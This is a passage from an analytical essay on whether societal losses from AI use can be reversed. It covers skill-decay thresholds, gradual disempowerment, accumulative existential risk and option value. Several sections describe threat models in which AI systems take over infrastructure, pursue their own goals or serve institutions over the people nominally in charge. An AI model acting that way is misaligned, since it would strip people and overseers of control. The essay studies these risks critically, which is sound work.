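With these numbers, a society can recover just by ending AI use until it has lost about 95% of its capacity, after which the loss is permanent. The length of a unit depends on how quickly people forget. When ρ is 1 and nobody explores, capacity halves in about 0.7 units. If a skill halves in seven years without practice, one unit is ten years, so a society using AI at full intensity would have about 50 years to change course. At 60% of full intensity, just past the tipping point, capacity would take about 32 units to reach the 95% loss instead of 5. The tipping point in AI use is therefore much less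 abrupt than the term suggests.

A society might still fail to stop in time, because familiar work goes on as usual while capacity falls. The loss shows only when conditions change and people have to switch to a better routine. In the model, the rate at which they manage this is roughly proportional to exp(−k/z), where z is capacity and k reflects how difficult the change is. If k is 1, a fall in capacity from 0.95 to 0.33 cuts the rate to about 13% of its original value, and a fall to 0.10 cuts it to about one ten-thousandth. Individual users also have weak reasons to hold back, because they get the gain in output today while much of the benefit of a capable workforce goes to other people. Battu shows that they will therefore use more AI than is best for society.

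Recovery from below the threshold is possible, but it takes more than ending AI use. The society can train people directly until capacity passes 0.046, or it can temporarily lower the threshold. For example, capacity is 0.024 after six units of full AI use. If people then raised their exploratory activity from its earlier level of 0.85 to 0.95, perhaps through apprenticeships and protected practice, the threshold would drop to about 0.013 and capacity would start to grow. An AI system that first asks users for their own diagnosis, or offers competing hypotheses for them to test, might also increase exploration, in which case all of Battu's results about decline would reverse.

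### What the threshold rests on

The threshold exists only because γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, halving a small stock of capacity cuts total learning to about a quarter, while total decay only halves. So learning falls faster than decay as the stock shrinks, and at some point decay exceeds learning. Setting γ above 1 amounts to assuming that rebuilding gets harder the less capacity is left. Battu defends this assumption by pointing out that people learn more from an hour of practice when they have mentors, established routines and colleagues who remember how things were done.

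The threshold depends heavily on γ. With the other numbers unchanged and no AI use, it is about 0.002 if γ is 1.5, so a society could lose almost all of its capacity and still recover. If γ is 3, the threshold is 0.24, and a society that lost three quarters of its capacity would be close to permanent decline. Battu gives no estimate of γ for any real skill.

When γ is below 1, the threshold disappears, because learning per unit of remaining capacity increases as capacity shrinks. With γ = 0.5, capacity falls only to 0.48 under full AI use and stays there. When AI use ends, it climbs back to about 0.96 however long the episode lasted, so the loss is reversible. In *The enrichment paradox*, people relearn in proportion to the skill they still have. This is close to the borderline case of γ = 1, where recovery can be very slow but needs no minimum capacity.

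Much of the disagreement between the first two views of soft losses can be stated as a disagreement about γ. People who expect recovery are in effect claiming that a few textbooks, or one foreign teacher, can help a great deal where almost nothing is left. That is more plausible for skills that people can learn from books than for tacit knowledge. Waldinger found that German science departments did not recover from the loss of their scientists, as we would expect if γ were above 1 for research. This is weak evidence for a threshold, though, because departments with permanently lower funding or status would have shown the same pattern.

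Battu's equation also has no teachers from abroad, and in the simulation AI use follows a fixed schedule, so nobody reacts as capacity falls. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises other accounts of gradual AI risk on similar grounds. He thinks they include the feedback that worsens the damage but omit the feedback that would limit it, such as protests, strikes and new rules. His example is the screenwriters' union, which bargained and went on strike over AI. Battu does allow, outside the main model, that low capacity could prompt an institution to protect training. If institutions did this early enough, a society might never reach the threshold, but somebody would first have to notice the decline.

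### Slow recovery, hysteresis and a ratchet

Suppose the number of trained specialists in a field fell sharply, the apparent cause ended twenty years ago, and the number is still far below its baseline. The field may be recovering slowly, or it may show hysteresis, meaning that the loss persists without its original cause. There may also be a ratchet, in which case the real cause never ended.

A single measurement cannot separate these explanations, and even a series of them may not. In the worked example with γ = 2, a society that ends full AI use after 5 units has a capacity of 0.050, and one that ends it after 5.2 units has 0.043. Ten units later, the first society has risen to 0.067 and the second has fallen to 0.036. Most surveys would report that both were stuck at roughly the same low level. But after ten more units, the first society is back at 0.9, while the second is still declining.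 A straight-line projection from the early years would have badly underestimated the first society's recovery.

A better test is to see what happens after a temporary push. If similar places that got no push are also catching up, the recovery was only slow. If only the places that got the push recover, and they keep their gains after it ends, the pattern is hysteresis. If the gains fade, a ratchet is the likely explanation. In Battu's equation, a ratchet corresponds to AI use that never stops. A training programme could then lift capacity back to 0.95, but it would fall below 0.05 again within about five units of time. Fading gains don't prove a ratchet, though, because gains also fade when the push is too small to cross a threshold. To tell the difference, somebody would have to try a larger push or find out whether the old pressures are still at work.

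For skills, researchers could run this test as an experiment. Battu suggests bringing teams to the same level of AI assistance by different routes and comparing how they handle unfamiliar problems. If only current use matters, the route should make no difference. Researchers could also withdraw the assistance and retrain a randomly chosen group, to see whether retraining has any effect beyond that of withdrawal.

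Researchers cannot randomly assign levels of trust or civil service quality to countries, so they have to study those losses through reforms, grants and other interventions made for unrelated reasons. The planned National Forensic Service in England and Wales will be one such intervention. Even if it opens on time in 2034 with enough money and staff, that will not show whether it has repaired the loss. The service could shrink the next time budgets tighten if forensic work is still the easiest thing for police forces to cut.

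## The view that AI could take away the means of repair

The first two views both leave people with some power to repair a loss. Townspeople can reopen a pharmacy, voters can demand a new laboratory, and in Battu's model a society can train people again even after crossing the threshold. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose that power. They argue that people may slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over work that those systems now need people to do. This would not require any AI system to rebel or AI to improve suddenly. They call the process gradual disempowerment and think it could become permanent.

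### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues start by claiming that today's large social systems serve people fairly well, though not automatically. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply because the systems depend on them. A government that treats its people badly enough loses taxes, recruits and willing officials, even if it never holds an election. This second influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

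Firms need workers, who use their wages to buy what they want from other firms. If AI does the same work for less, firms that keep their human staff lose business to firms that don't. As wages fall, households account for a smaller share of spending, and firms have less reason to supply what they want. People also lose their part in decisions, because having a manager check every choice an AI makes slows the firm down. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, points out that teams of people and AI could outcompete purely human teams even when the mixed teams' work departs from what people value.

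Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely more and more on AI to decide which laws to pass, write them and explain existing law. Human judgement might then look like "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized". If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do much of the policing, a government can ignore citizens whose cooperation it once needed.

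*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to rentier states, which live on income from oil rather than taxes on their citizens' work. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend heavily on public jobs, schools and health care. They better support the narrower claim that a state with little need for its people's taxes may look after them while giving them little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but it still taxes its workers heavily, so it doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing them.

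People have always both made culture and consumed it. A belief that leaves its followers unable to work or feed themselves tends to die out with them. Harmful ideas lose this limit once AI produces most of what people read and watch and the economy no longer depends on human work. For example, an employer today may lose money when an AI companion keeps its workers awake all night, and so has a reason to object. If nobody employs the companion's users, there is one fewer party with a reason to object.

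### How losses in one domain spread to the others

At present people can use one of these systems to correct another. Voters can ask a parliament to regulate an employer, and a newspaper can expose a corrupt minister. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose influence over all three systems at once. Suppose that most income in a country goes to the owners of AI companies. The owners can fund campaigns and buy media outlets. The legislature may then tax AI lightly, and commentators may present this as common sense. More firms replace their staff with AI, and the owners' share of income rises again. Anyone who wants to reverse this needs votes, money or an audience, and losing any one of them makes the others harder to get.

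This is why they describe the result as "effectively irreversible". No physical law would stop people from taking back control, but they would have lost the tools to do it. In the mildest version, people live comfortably but no longer decide much. Jedlička notes that the extreme version likens people to cattle on an industrial farm.

However, feedback between the three systems does not by itself explain why things would get worse. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asked why systems that start out serving people would not keep one another doing so. Wealthy households could go on buying the culture they like and electing governments that protect their wealth. Pierson's account of increasing returns also implies that established institutions resist change whether they are good or bad. The argument therefore depends on the initial change, the replacement of human work,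 being strong enough to overcome that resistance. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the feedback could easily go in either direction, which is a reason for concern but not for expecting the worse outcome.

### A sudden catastrophe or an accumulation of small ones

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes slow disaster more generally. An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Most discussion of such risks from AI has concerned what she calls decisive risk, an abrupt event such as a superintelligent system taking over the world's infrastructure in pursuit of some goal. Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Society may partly recover between shocks, but its ability to correct itself shrinks, and each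 new problem becomes more likely to worsen the others.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and people who have stopped trusting official information are slow to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and governments too busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response.

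The years before the blackout in Kasirzadeh's scenario are a clear case of soft loss, since trust and institutions decay while everything physical still works, but the wars and failing hospitals at the end go beyond that. The scenario is therefore mainly about how soft losses could turn a survivable shock into a physical catastrophe, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think soft losses could be permanent without any such shock.

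Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, so that a local outbreak of COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a better explanation of why damage might spread further than it used to than of why people could not repair it. The same connections helped countries recover from the pandemic by sharing research and vaccines. Her case for an unrecoverable collapse relies more on the gradual loss of resilience, and she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

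### A model in which capacity can only fall

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo extends Kulveit's argument and tries to put dates on the process. Sahoo argues that AI systems competing for attention will push governments towards visible emergencies and away from slow dangers. Each emergency uses up money and staff. An economist who could forecast the next crisis has to keep dealing with the current one, and eventually leaves. Sahoo calls this a "capacity cascade". Once too few such people remain, the department is past Sahoo's reversibility threshold, and any money to rebuild it would have to come out of emergency work.

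The model tracks human decision-making capacity, C, from year to year:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD − αu)

D is the share of decisions handed to AI, and u is 1 in years when human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so a government that delegates every decision and leaves its human capacity unused loses 17% of that capacity a year. Half is gone in under four years, and less than 4% is left after 18. In the simulation, capacity falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. With ordinary safeguards, such as a public register where citizens can contest AI decisions, the fall takes 25 to 35 years according to the main text, though a chart in the paper shows about 25.

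These dates are weak evidence about real governments. The published equation has no term that increases capacity, so a simulated government can at best keep what it has. The simulation therefore cannot test whether recovery is possible. Another chart does show capacity recovering under the most ambitious reforms, but the equation does not allow this. Battu's model, by contrast, includes learning and can produce either recovery or decline. Sahoo's decay rates are also poorly supported. One source for the 9% figure is a psychology article whose title states that verbal short-term memory does not decay with time, and the article does not address how fast ministries lose knowledge.

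The paper's reasoning about budgets is more useful. It would explain why a loss goes unrepaired even when everyone involved acts sensibly, as with police spending on forensic work. Sahoo's remedies follow from the same reasoning and include constitutionally protected budgets for long-term work and a rule that people must make certain decisions themselves, even when AI would be faster.

### Whether lost wages mean lost votes and property

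Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that all of them would lose economic power. People would still own the factories and computers. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners. If they do, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because firms can build more computers quickly. Governments can tax whatever remains. Owners could also have AI invest for them, so they would need no special skill to keep their share. Davidson expects this to concentrate power in a few people, which is a serious danger but different from everybody losing power.

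Kulveit replied that property is only secure while a state enforces it, and that people without property would depend on the state for a share of the tax revenue. Owners and non-owners would therefore both need the government to behave well when it had less reason to. Another participant, answering on Kulveit's behalf, said that a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

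Formal rights can also outlast real control. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Medieval kings had a large say in what its forerunners collected and could spend the money, while today's king has little connection to it beyond the name. But as another reader pointed out, English kings did not lose this power unnoticed. Charles I was executed during the struggle with Parliament, and James II was deposed. The example is good evidence that a legal title can survive the loss of power, but it gives little reason to expect the loss itself to be quiet.

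People might instead keep rights that have no economic backing. Retired people still vote, own houses and win court cases, though no employer needs their work. But they are a minority in a society whose other members work and expect to retire one day. No country's experience shows whether such rights would last if nearly everybody were in their position.

It also matters who would control the AI. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and asks separately whether people would lose theirs. The distinction is useful because power here includes money, so an AI system that manages a billion-pound fund has substantial power even if the owner can replace it at any time.

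One reader commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks people would be safe if everyone had an AI that faithfully represented them, and takes Kulveit and colleagues to disagree. Kulveit gives a possible reason in his reply to Davidson. He expects the AI systems of governments and companies to serve those organisations rather than the people nominally in charge. If a government's AI served the state as a whole, ministers would only approve what it proposed. If it served the president personally, the result would be a dictatorship, which he expects citizens and much of the state to resist. Davidson asks why ministers who saw this happening would not change the AI's instructions. He guesses that if developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a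 catastrophe caused by AI that pursues its own goals.

### Whether people would notice and react

Davidson also thinks that a gradual threat gives people time to study it as it develops and to use AI to help them respond, whereas a sudden takeover might be over before anyone could act. If he is right, most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

Jedlička goes further and argues that the slow scenarios are unlikely because they assume the public stays passive. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than those workers were. Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union has stronger worker protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tighter control over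 how companies use AI, so a single worldwide slide into disempowerment looks implausible. People who expect very powerful AI may even react before it arrives, strongly enough to change how it develops. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", and it means that a warning about disempowerment could help to prevent it.

People can only react to changes they notice, and some losses of control are hard to see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that human control over military AI may shrink too subtly for anyone to detect before commanders have given up their authority. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) similarly argues that by the time job displacement shows up in tax receipts and political anger, the damage to institutions may already be deep. Neither paper gives evidence of how long the delay would be, and Jedlička's examples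 suggest that people who lose their livelihoods notice quickly.

Protest works partly because somebody needs the protesters. The screenwriters' strike threatened studios because they needed scripts. A studio that could make films without writers could ignore a strike, and a government that could police its streets with AI could worry less about a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues assume that such a security apparatus would prevent revolution. Jedlička thinks they pass over the possibility of conflict too quickly, but concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived and that a suppressed uprising might lock a society into its course permanently. He also warns that the record of past self-correction may be biased, since we mostly know about societies that survived.

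Protest and strikes are therefore most useful early, while employers and governments still depend on people. Jedlička's argument is strong for that period but weakens the longer the public waits. Much depends on whether the public reacts before that dependence ends. The current record of strikes and new AI laws cannot settle this, because it comes from a time when people still have plenty to withhold.

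Differences between countries help only if they last. A country that kept people in charge could later advise others on how to rebuild, as Japan learned from the West. But it would be under pressure to copy its rivals if AI made them much richer or better armed. Davidson thinks that a handful of governments and companies could agree to stop such a race, because they would deal with one another repeatedly and could use AI to negotiate. The best opposing case he can make is that they fail because hundreds of officials and executives have a say, each country refuses to let the others inspect its AI, and many leaders have come to believe that nothing valuable is at stake. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that a leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards.

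### Falling influence, unrepaired losses and impossible repair

The argument contains three claims that need separate evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a related distinction between the erosion of human agency and the loss of any realistic way to restore it, and notes that handing decisions to AI does not prove that people have no realistic way to regain their agency.

The first claim is that people's influence falls, which Kulveit and colleagues attribute mainly to competition between firms and between states. The rentier states are partial evidence that governments listen less to people whose taxes they don't need. But Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will do nearly all kinds of work, including governing, more cheaply than people, and that votes and legal rights lose much of their force once the people who hold them are no longer economically necessary. The second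 assumption has not yet been tested in any country, including Norway.

The second claim is that nobody restores the lost influence. This is a claim of soft irreversibility and does not depend on the more dramatic assumptions. The Forensic Science Service stayed closed for more than a decade although ministers had the power to replace it. Budgets, rivalry between countries and people who profit from the new arrangement could likewise prevent repair on a much larger scale. The critics' best evidence against this claim is that workers and voters have often reacted to new technology, sometimes with lasting success.

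The third claim is that nobody could restore it. This goes beyond soft irreversibility, and Kulveit and colleagues give it the least support. It would be true only if AI had replaced people in enforcement as well as production, no country remained an exception, and even presidents and owners had lost control. If a small group stayed in charge, as Davidson expects, its members could still give power back. In Pols and Romijn's terms, the change might then be irreversible for everyone else but not for that group.

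Some critics accept part of this claim. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* thinks complete disempowerment is unlikely as long as three present conditions hold, including that AI systems lack strong property rights and that there is no global war. But the same reader agrees that any of these conditions would be hard to restore once lost. Kulveit and colleagues list finding the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically weakened among their research priorities. They have not yet shown where those points are, or that a society that passed one could not return.

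## When slow recovery counts as no recovery

Kulveit and colleagues have not shown at what point a society would lose the power to take back control. Anyone looking for that point first has to decide how slow a recovery can be before it no longer counts as one. Climate scientists, legal scholars and writers on AI regulation have each set that limit for their own purposes, and a loss can be irreversible under one definition and reversible under another.

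### Definitions from climate science, law and AI policy

The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a changed state as irreversible on a given time scale if recovery "due to natural processes takes substantially longer than the time scale of interest". The same warming can therefore be irreversible over a century but reversible over 100,000 years. An earlier IPCC definition, quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014), instead compares the recovery time with the time the system took to reach the changed state.

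Comparing recovery time with the time a loss took, as the older definition does, gives odd results for social losses. The British government wound down the Forensic Science Service in 15 months, so the closure would count as irreversible even if rebuilding the service took only five years. The loss of a craft that faded over 80 years and took 60 to revive would count as reversible, although almost everyone who remembered the craft would be dead. The newer wording avoids both results but leaves the choice of time scale to whoever applies it.

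The phrase "natural processes" is also hard to apply to societies. A forest can regrow if people leave it alone, but a society recovers only through what people do. The nearest equivalent is recovery through ordinary business such as hiring, trading and teaching, without any special effort. Customers may drift back to a market this way, but a closed public agency almost never returns without a vote to fund it, so a literal reading of the definition would make nearly every closure irreversible. For institutions, deliberate repair has to count too, so what the repair costs and who wants it also matter.

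In his 2008 essay on environmental harm, Sunstein suggests that reversibility is a matter of degree, so one should ask how much it would cost to restore the earlier state and how long it would take. Permanence alone does not make a loss important. An extracted wisdom tooth never grows back, for example, but wisdom teeth need no special protection.

*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) connects this idea with a test that American courts use. A court may issue a preliminary injunction, an order that freezes a situation until trial, only if the person asking for it would otherwise suffer "irreparable harm". A loss is irreversible if the earlier state cannot return. It is irreparable if nothing can restore that state, if the available remedies are not enough, or if outsiders can never know whether they are enough.

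A harm can be reversible and still irreparable. If a government closes a newspaper a month before an election and a court reopens it a month after the vote, the newspaper is back as it was, but its readers have voted without its reporting. A harm can also be irreversible but reparable, as when a baker's van burns out and an insurer pays for one just as good.

The clause about outsiders matters for institutions because a rebuilt inspectorate may have the old name, staff numbers and budget, yet nobody may know whether it is as good as the old one until a crisis tests it. A blog post on patent law, *Sunstein on Irreparability, Irreversibility, and Injunctions* (2018), explains that Sunstein's claim about unique losses may need support from a claim about uncertainty, since judges often do not know how to value such a loss in money and will not know later either.

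The third definition, from Duseja's *Beyond Remediation* (2026), concerns AI directly. The paper compares four sets of rules or guidance: the European Union's AI Act, a risk framework from the American standards agency NIST, a British white paper, and an incident-reporting scheme from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Duseja argues that they work well for harms that authorities can detect, trace to somebody and largely put right afterwards, but thinks they need an explicit threshold beyond which regulators also require safeguards in advance. That threshold is "effectively irreversible harm", where people cannot feasibly get back to "functional equivalence" with the earlier state soon enough to matter for regulators. The examples are AI-generated misinformation and defamation, and large-scale job losses to automation.

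A harm crosses the threshold if nobody can restore the old function, it damages trust or credibility across many decisions, and it spreads faster than authorities can correct it. If a harm is irreversible but local, the company responsible should pay even if nobody proves it was at fault. If the harm is systemic, developers must build in protections beforehand, such as records of where content came from. Job losses from automation are a matter for economic policy, because the technology is working as intended.

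"Functional equivalence" is a useful standard because it requires restoring the old work, not the old organisation. The rest of the proposal fits soft losses less well. A national forensic laboratory was feasible throughout the years in which England and Wales had none, so a feasibility test would have classed the closure of the old one as reversible. The closure of a laboratory also does not spread through a network. Damages, by definition, do not make good a loss that is irreparable in Sunstein's sense, though the prospect of paying them may make companies more careful.

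### A test with five questions

None of these definitions is enough for losses that people could repair but don't. The table sets out a fuller test, drawn partly from the definitions and partly from a synthesis of arguments about why repairs do or don't happen.

| Question | Origin |
|---|---|
| What function did the society lose, and against what baseline? | Duseja for functional equivalence, Sunstein for the condition that the loss be serious |
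| By when must it return? | IPCC, Sunstein and Duseja, who all make irreversibility relative to a time scale |
| Does it return once the cause is gone? | Adapted from the IPCC's "natural processes" |
| Do people, records or working examples survive to rebuild from? | Synthesis |
| Does anyone able to pay for rebuilding gain by it? | Synthesis |

The question about survivors has some precedent in Pols and Romijn, who ask whether a party has or can acquire the means of repair. It also reflects Waldinger's finding that science departments recovered from losing buildings but not from losing scientists. The question about who pays comes from Liebowitz and Margolis, who expect people to escape a bad outcome mainly where somebody can collect part of the gain.

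Once the recovery horizon has passed, we can check whether the function is back. Before then, any verdict is a forecast based on what caused the loss, what survives and who would pay for repair. If the function returns by itself fast enough, no repair is needed. If it has to be rebuilt and somebody with the means would profit, repair is likely, though it may come late. If the means survive but nobody who could pay has a reason to, the loss is a clear case of soft irreversibility. If the means no longer survive anywhere, the loss is physical and incentives no longer matter.

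Researchers should also decide, before looking at the data, how much recovery is enough and how soon it must happen. By the more cautious of Davis and Weinstein's estimates, the bombed Japanese cities failed to recover if they had to regain 90% of their wartime losses within 15 years, but they did recover if they had 20 years.

### The test applied to a closed laboratory

In an imaginary country that depends on cattle, the government runs a laboratory with 40 staff that can identify a dangerous livestock disease within a day of receiving a sample. An outbreak comes about once every 45 years. During a recession the government closes the laboratory and sends samples to a company abroad, which takes a week.

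The country has lost the ability to get a test result in a day. A new laboratory would not restore that ability if its results took four days. If farmers only ever needed results within a week, they have lost nothing. The loss is serious only if the disease can spread to many farms in the extra six days. The baseline should be the laboratory's typical performance over about its last ten years, because its best year would exaggerate the loss and its last year, when good staff were already leaving, would understate it.

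A human lifetime is much too long a recovery horizon here, though it is sensible for losses that people feel every day. If outbreaks occur once every 45 years on average, the chance of one within 80 years is more than 80%, and the chance within ten years is about 20%. A government that will not accept a risk above about 20% has to use a horizon of ten years or less.

The recession ends after three years, but the laboratory stays shut. Vets have signed contracts with the foreign company, and the university has dropped the course that used to train new staff. This is hysteresis if one large grant would bring the laboratory back for good. If the finance ministry would go on trimming the budget of any laboratory that had found no outbreaks, the real cause of the closure is still present.

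For a while after the closure, the country still has the means to rebuild, including a freezer of old samples, the written procedures and most of the 40 staff. Perhaps five of the staff can recognise an unusual strain that the standard test misses. Two years after the closure, those five could train successors. After twelve years, four have retired, and the government would have to send trainees to a neighbouring country that still has a good laboratory. Rebuilding is still possible then, but it takes longer and costs more.

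Nobody who could pay for the laboratory has much reason to. Farmers would benefit most, but in an ordinary year each loses almost nothing without it, and each would be protected even if only the others paid. The finance minister would bear the cost now, but the credit would go to whoever holds office during the next outbreak. So the forecast is that the laboratory will not return within ten years, even though nothing prevents it. This could change if one exporter handled most of the country's beef, because it would lose its foreign markets in an outbreak and might well pay for the laboratory itself.

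An outbreak would change the forecast too, since voters would then demand a laboratory and ministers would compete to open one. The laboratory would return just after the outbreak it was needed for, even though a record of the country's institutions might later show a closure followed by a successful rebuild. Recovery should therefore be judged by when the laboratory returned and whether anyone could have used its function in between.

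### The value of keeping a choice open

Such a forecast is most useful before the closure. In 1974, the economists Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and, separately, the French economist Claude Henry worked out how irreversibility should affect a decision. In an example Sunstein takes from Arrow and Fisher, a government can keep a redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it, but does not yet know how much the forest will be worth. If it waits, it can still choose after learning more, whereas anything it learns after the forest is cleared comes too late to change the decision. Losing that choice is a cost of logging that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

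The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the quasi-option value, often just called the option value, as the gain in expected benefit from waiting. In environmental economics, "option value" also has another meaning, which involves people's dislike of risk. The argument here holds even for a government that cares only about average outcomes. It requires an uncertain future, a choice the government cannot undo, and a chance to learn something before choosing again.

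A simple version of the laboratory example has two ten-year periods. Upkeep costs 8 per period in some unit of money. No outbreak can occur in the first period. In the second, the country needs the laboratory with probability 0.2, in which case the laboratory prevents losses of 60. Closing it costs nothing and brings in nothing.

If the government has to decide now for both periods, keeping the laboratory is worth

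−8 − 8 + 0.2 × 60 = −4

Closing is worth 0, so the government should close it. Now suppose that it can keep the laboratory for one period and then decide again, when it will know whether the disease has reached a neighbouring country. If there is no threat, it closes the laboratory and saves the second payment. If there is a threat, it pays 8 and gains 60, a net benefit of 52. Keeping the laboratory for now is worth

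−8 + 0.2 × 52 = +2.4

So the government should keep the laboratory. With the same costs and probabilities as before, being able to wait makes keeping it worth 6.4 more, because the government avoids the second payment of 8 in the 80% of cases where it turns out not to need the laboratory. By the OECD's definition, the option value is only 2.4, because the best choice without waiting was closing the laboratory (worth 0) rather than keeping it (worth −4).

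A government that decides once should keep the laboratory only if the probability of needing it is above about 27%, while one that can decide again should keep it if the probability is above about 15%. Being able to decide again therefore changes the decision only when the probability is between these two thresholds. Many agencies that prepare for emergencies probably face probabilities in this range, though these are usually hard to estimate.

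The value of keeping the laboratory also depends on learning in time whether an outbreak is coming. If the disease gives no warning, the government will know no more when deciding about the second period than it did about the first, and keeping the laboratory is worth −4 again. If the warning is sometimes wrong, the value lies between −4 and what it would be with a perfect warning. For a warning system that is equally accurate whether or not an outbreak is coming, keeping the laboratory is worthwhile only if the warning is right at least 86% of the time. At 90% it is worth +0.72, and at 80% it is worth −0.96.

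Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher's case assumes the information arrives with time, whatever the government decides. This fits the laboratory, because the disease spreads abroad in either case, but not an agency whose usefulness nobody can judge until it is gone. A government that does not know how many complaints an ombudsman prevents would not find out by keeping the office open for another ten years, but it might by closing the office in one region for a year. In such cases, a small, reversible closure can be worth more than waiting.

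### How the rebuild cost changes the answer

So far the closure has been permanent. Suppose instead that the government can rebuild the laboratory in the second period at a cost R, on top of the usual upkeep. Closing now saves 8 for certain, but there is a 0.2 probability that the government will have to pay R later. The expected cost of rebuilding equals the saving when 0.2 × R = 8, which gives R = 40. If rebuilding costs less than 40, closing is the better choice because it saves more than the expected cost of rebuilding.

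| Rebuild cost R | Better choice now | If the laboratory has closed and an outbreak threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | Close it | Rebuild |
| 40 to 52 | Keep it | Rebuild |
| Above 52 | Keep it | Do without |

If R is above 52, rebuilding the laboratory costs more than its net benefit, so nobody would do it even when the country needs the laboratory. A finance minister who refuses to rebuild at that point is acting sensibly, because the mistake was the original closure, which has by then become a soft loss. Since reversibility is a matter of cost, as Sunstein points out, the government needs to know only roughly how R compares with 40 and 52, not whether the closure is "irreversible".

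Who gains from the laboratory also affects whether it is rebuilt. Suppose the ministry in charge counts only half the benefit of 60, because the rest goes to farmers whose votes it does not need. For the ministry, a working laboratory in an outbreak is then worth 30 − 8 = 22, so it will rebuild only if R is below 22. The country gains from rebuilding at any cost up to 52, so if R is between 22 and 52, the laboratory stays shut although it is worth rebuilding. The same undercounting would have led the ministry to close the laboratory in the first place, since keeping it is worth −8 + 0.2 × 22 = −3.6 to the ministry and +2.4 to the country.

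In practice R is neither fixed nor known. A government might close the laboratory after correctly estimating that a rebuild would cost 30 that year. If the specialists have retired by the time of the outbreak, R may have risen to 60, which makes the closure permanent. The estimate should use the rebuild cost at the time of need, but officials find today's cost much easier to work out. A slow rebuild can also make the closure permanent. If rebuilding takes four years and the disease spreads in weeks, no amount of money will restore the laboratory in time, and the government should treat the closure as final.

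There is little evidence on how large option value is in real decisions, and what exists comes from environmental policy. The OECD describes a study by Bulte and colleagues of tropical forest in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation. But it mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The same may be true of public agencies. If a government undercounts what its laboratory does in normal years, correcting that could affect the decision more than any allowance for option value.

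### When preserving one option closes another

The main objection to this reasoning is that preserving one option can foreclose others. The government never recovers the 8 it spends on upkeep, and it might have used that money for something else with a deadline, such as keeping a vaccine factory that is about to move abroad. A surviving laboratory may also have staff and allies who block a better arrangement.

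Sunstein raises this objection about climate policy. The American judge Richard Posner had argued that modest cuts in emissions now would buy an option to slow global warming more cheaply later. Sunstein thinks this is right but incomplete. Owners can't recoup what they spend on new power stations and factories if the cuts turn out to be unnecessary, and a country that gives up coal may turn to nuclear power, which can also cause irreversible harms. "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility," he writes. The value of flexibility can therefore be a reason to delay protecting the environment.

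Ordinary people seem to value waiting in this way. In a survey that the OECD describes, Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people about improving the water of Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents implicitly wanted compensation for acting now rather than waiting a year to learn more, and it came to over three quarters of what they would pay on average for the improvement. The sample is small, but in this survey the option value of waiting counted against the policy that would have protected the lake.

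Closing an agency can also preserve an option, because the government can still choose whether to rebuild. Suppose that R is equally likely to be 20 or 80, and that the government will find out which before it has to choose. It would rebuild only if R were 20, for a net gain of 32, so closing is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 32 = 3.2, more than the 2.4 from keeping the laboratory. If R were certain to equal its average of 50, which is above 40, keeping the laboratory would be better. The drawback of closing is that the country will go without the laboratory in half of the cases where it needs it.

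Sunstein replies that one has to weigh how likely and how large the losses are on every side, and that irreversibility is only one consideration. On climate, he concludes that the irreversible losses from warming justify the irreversible costs of cutting emissions. Courts have also faced cases with irreparable harm on both sides. Some American appeal courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable and that an injunction should follow, except where the injunction would itself do irreparable harm. For instance, an order to close a logging road could stop foresters from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread. The Supreme Court later rejected the presumption and told judges to balance the harms.

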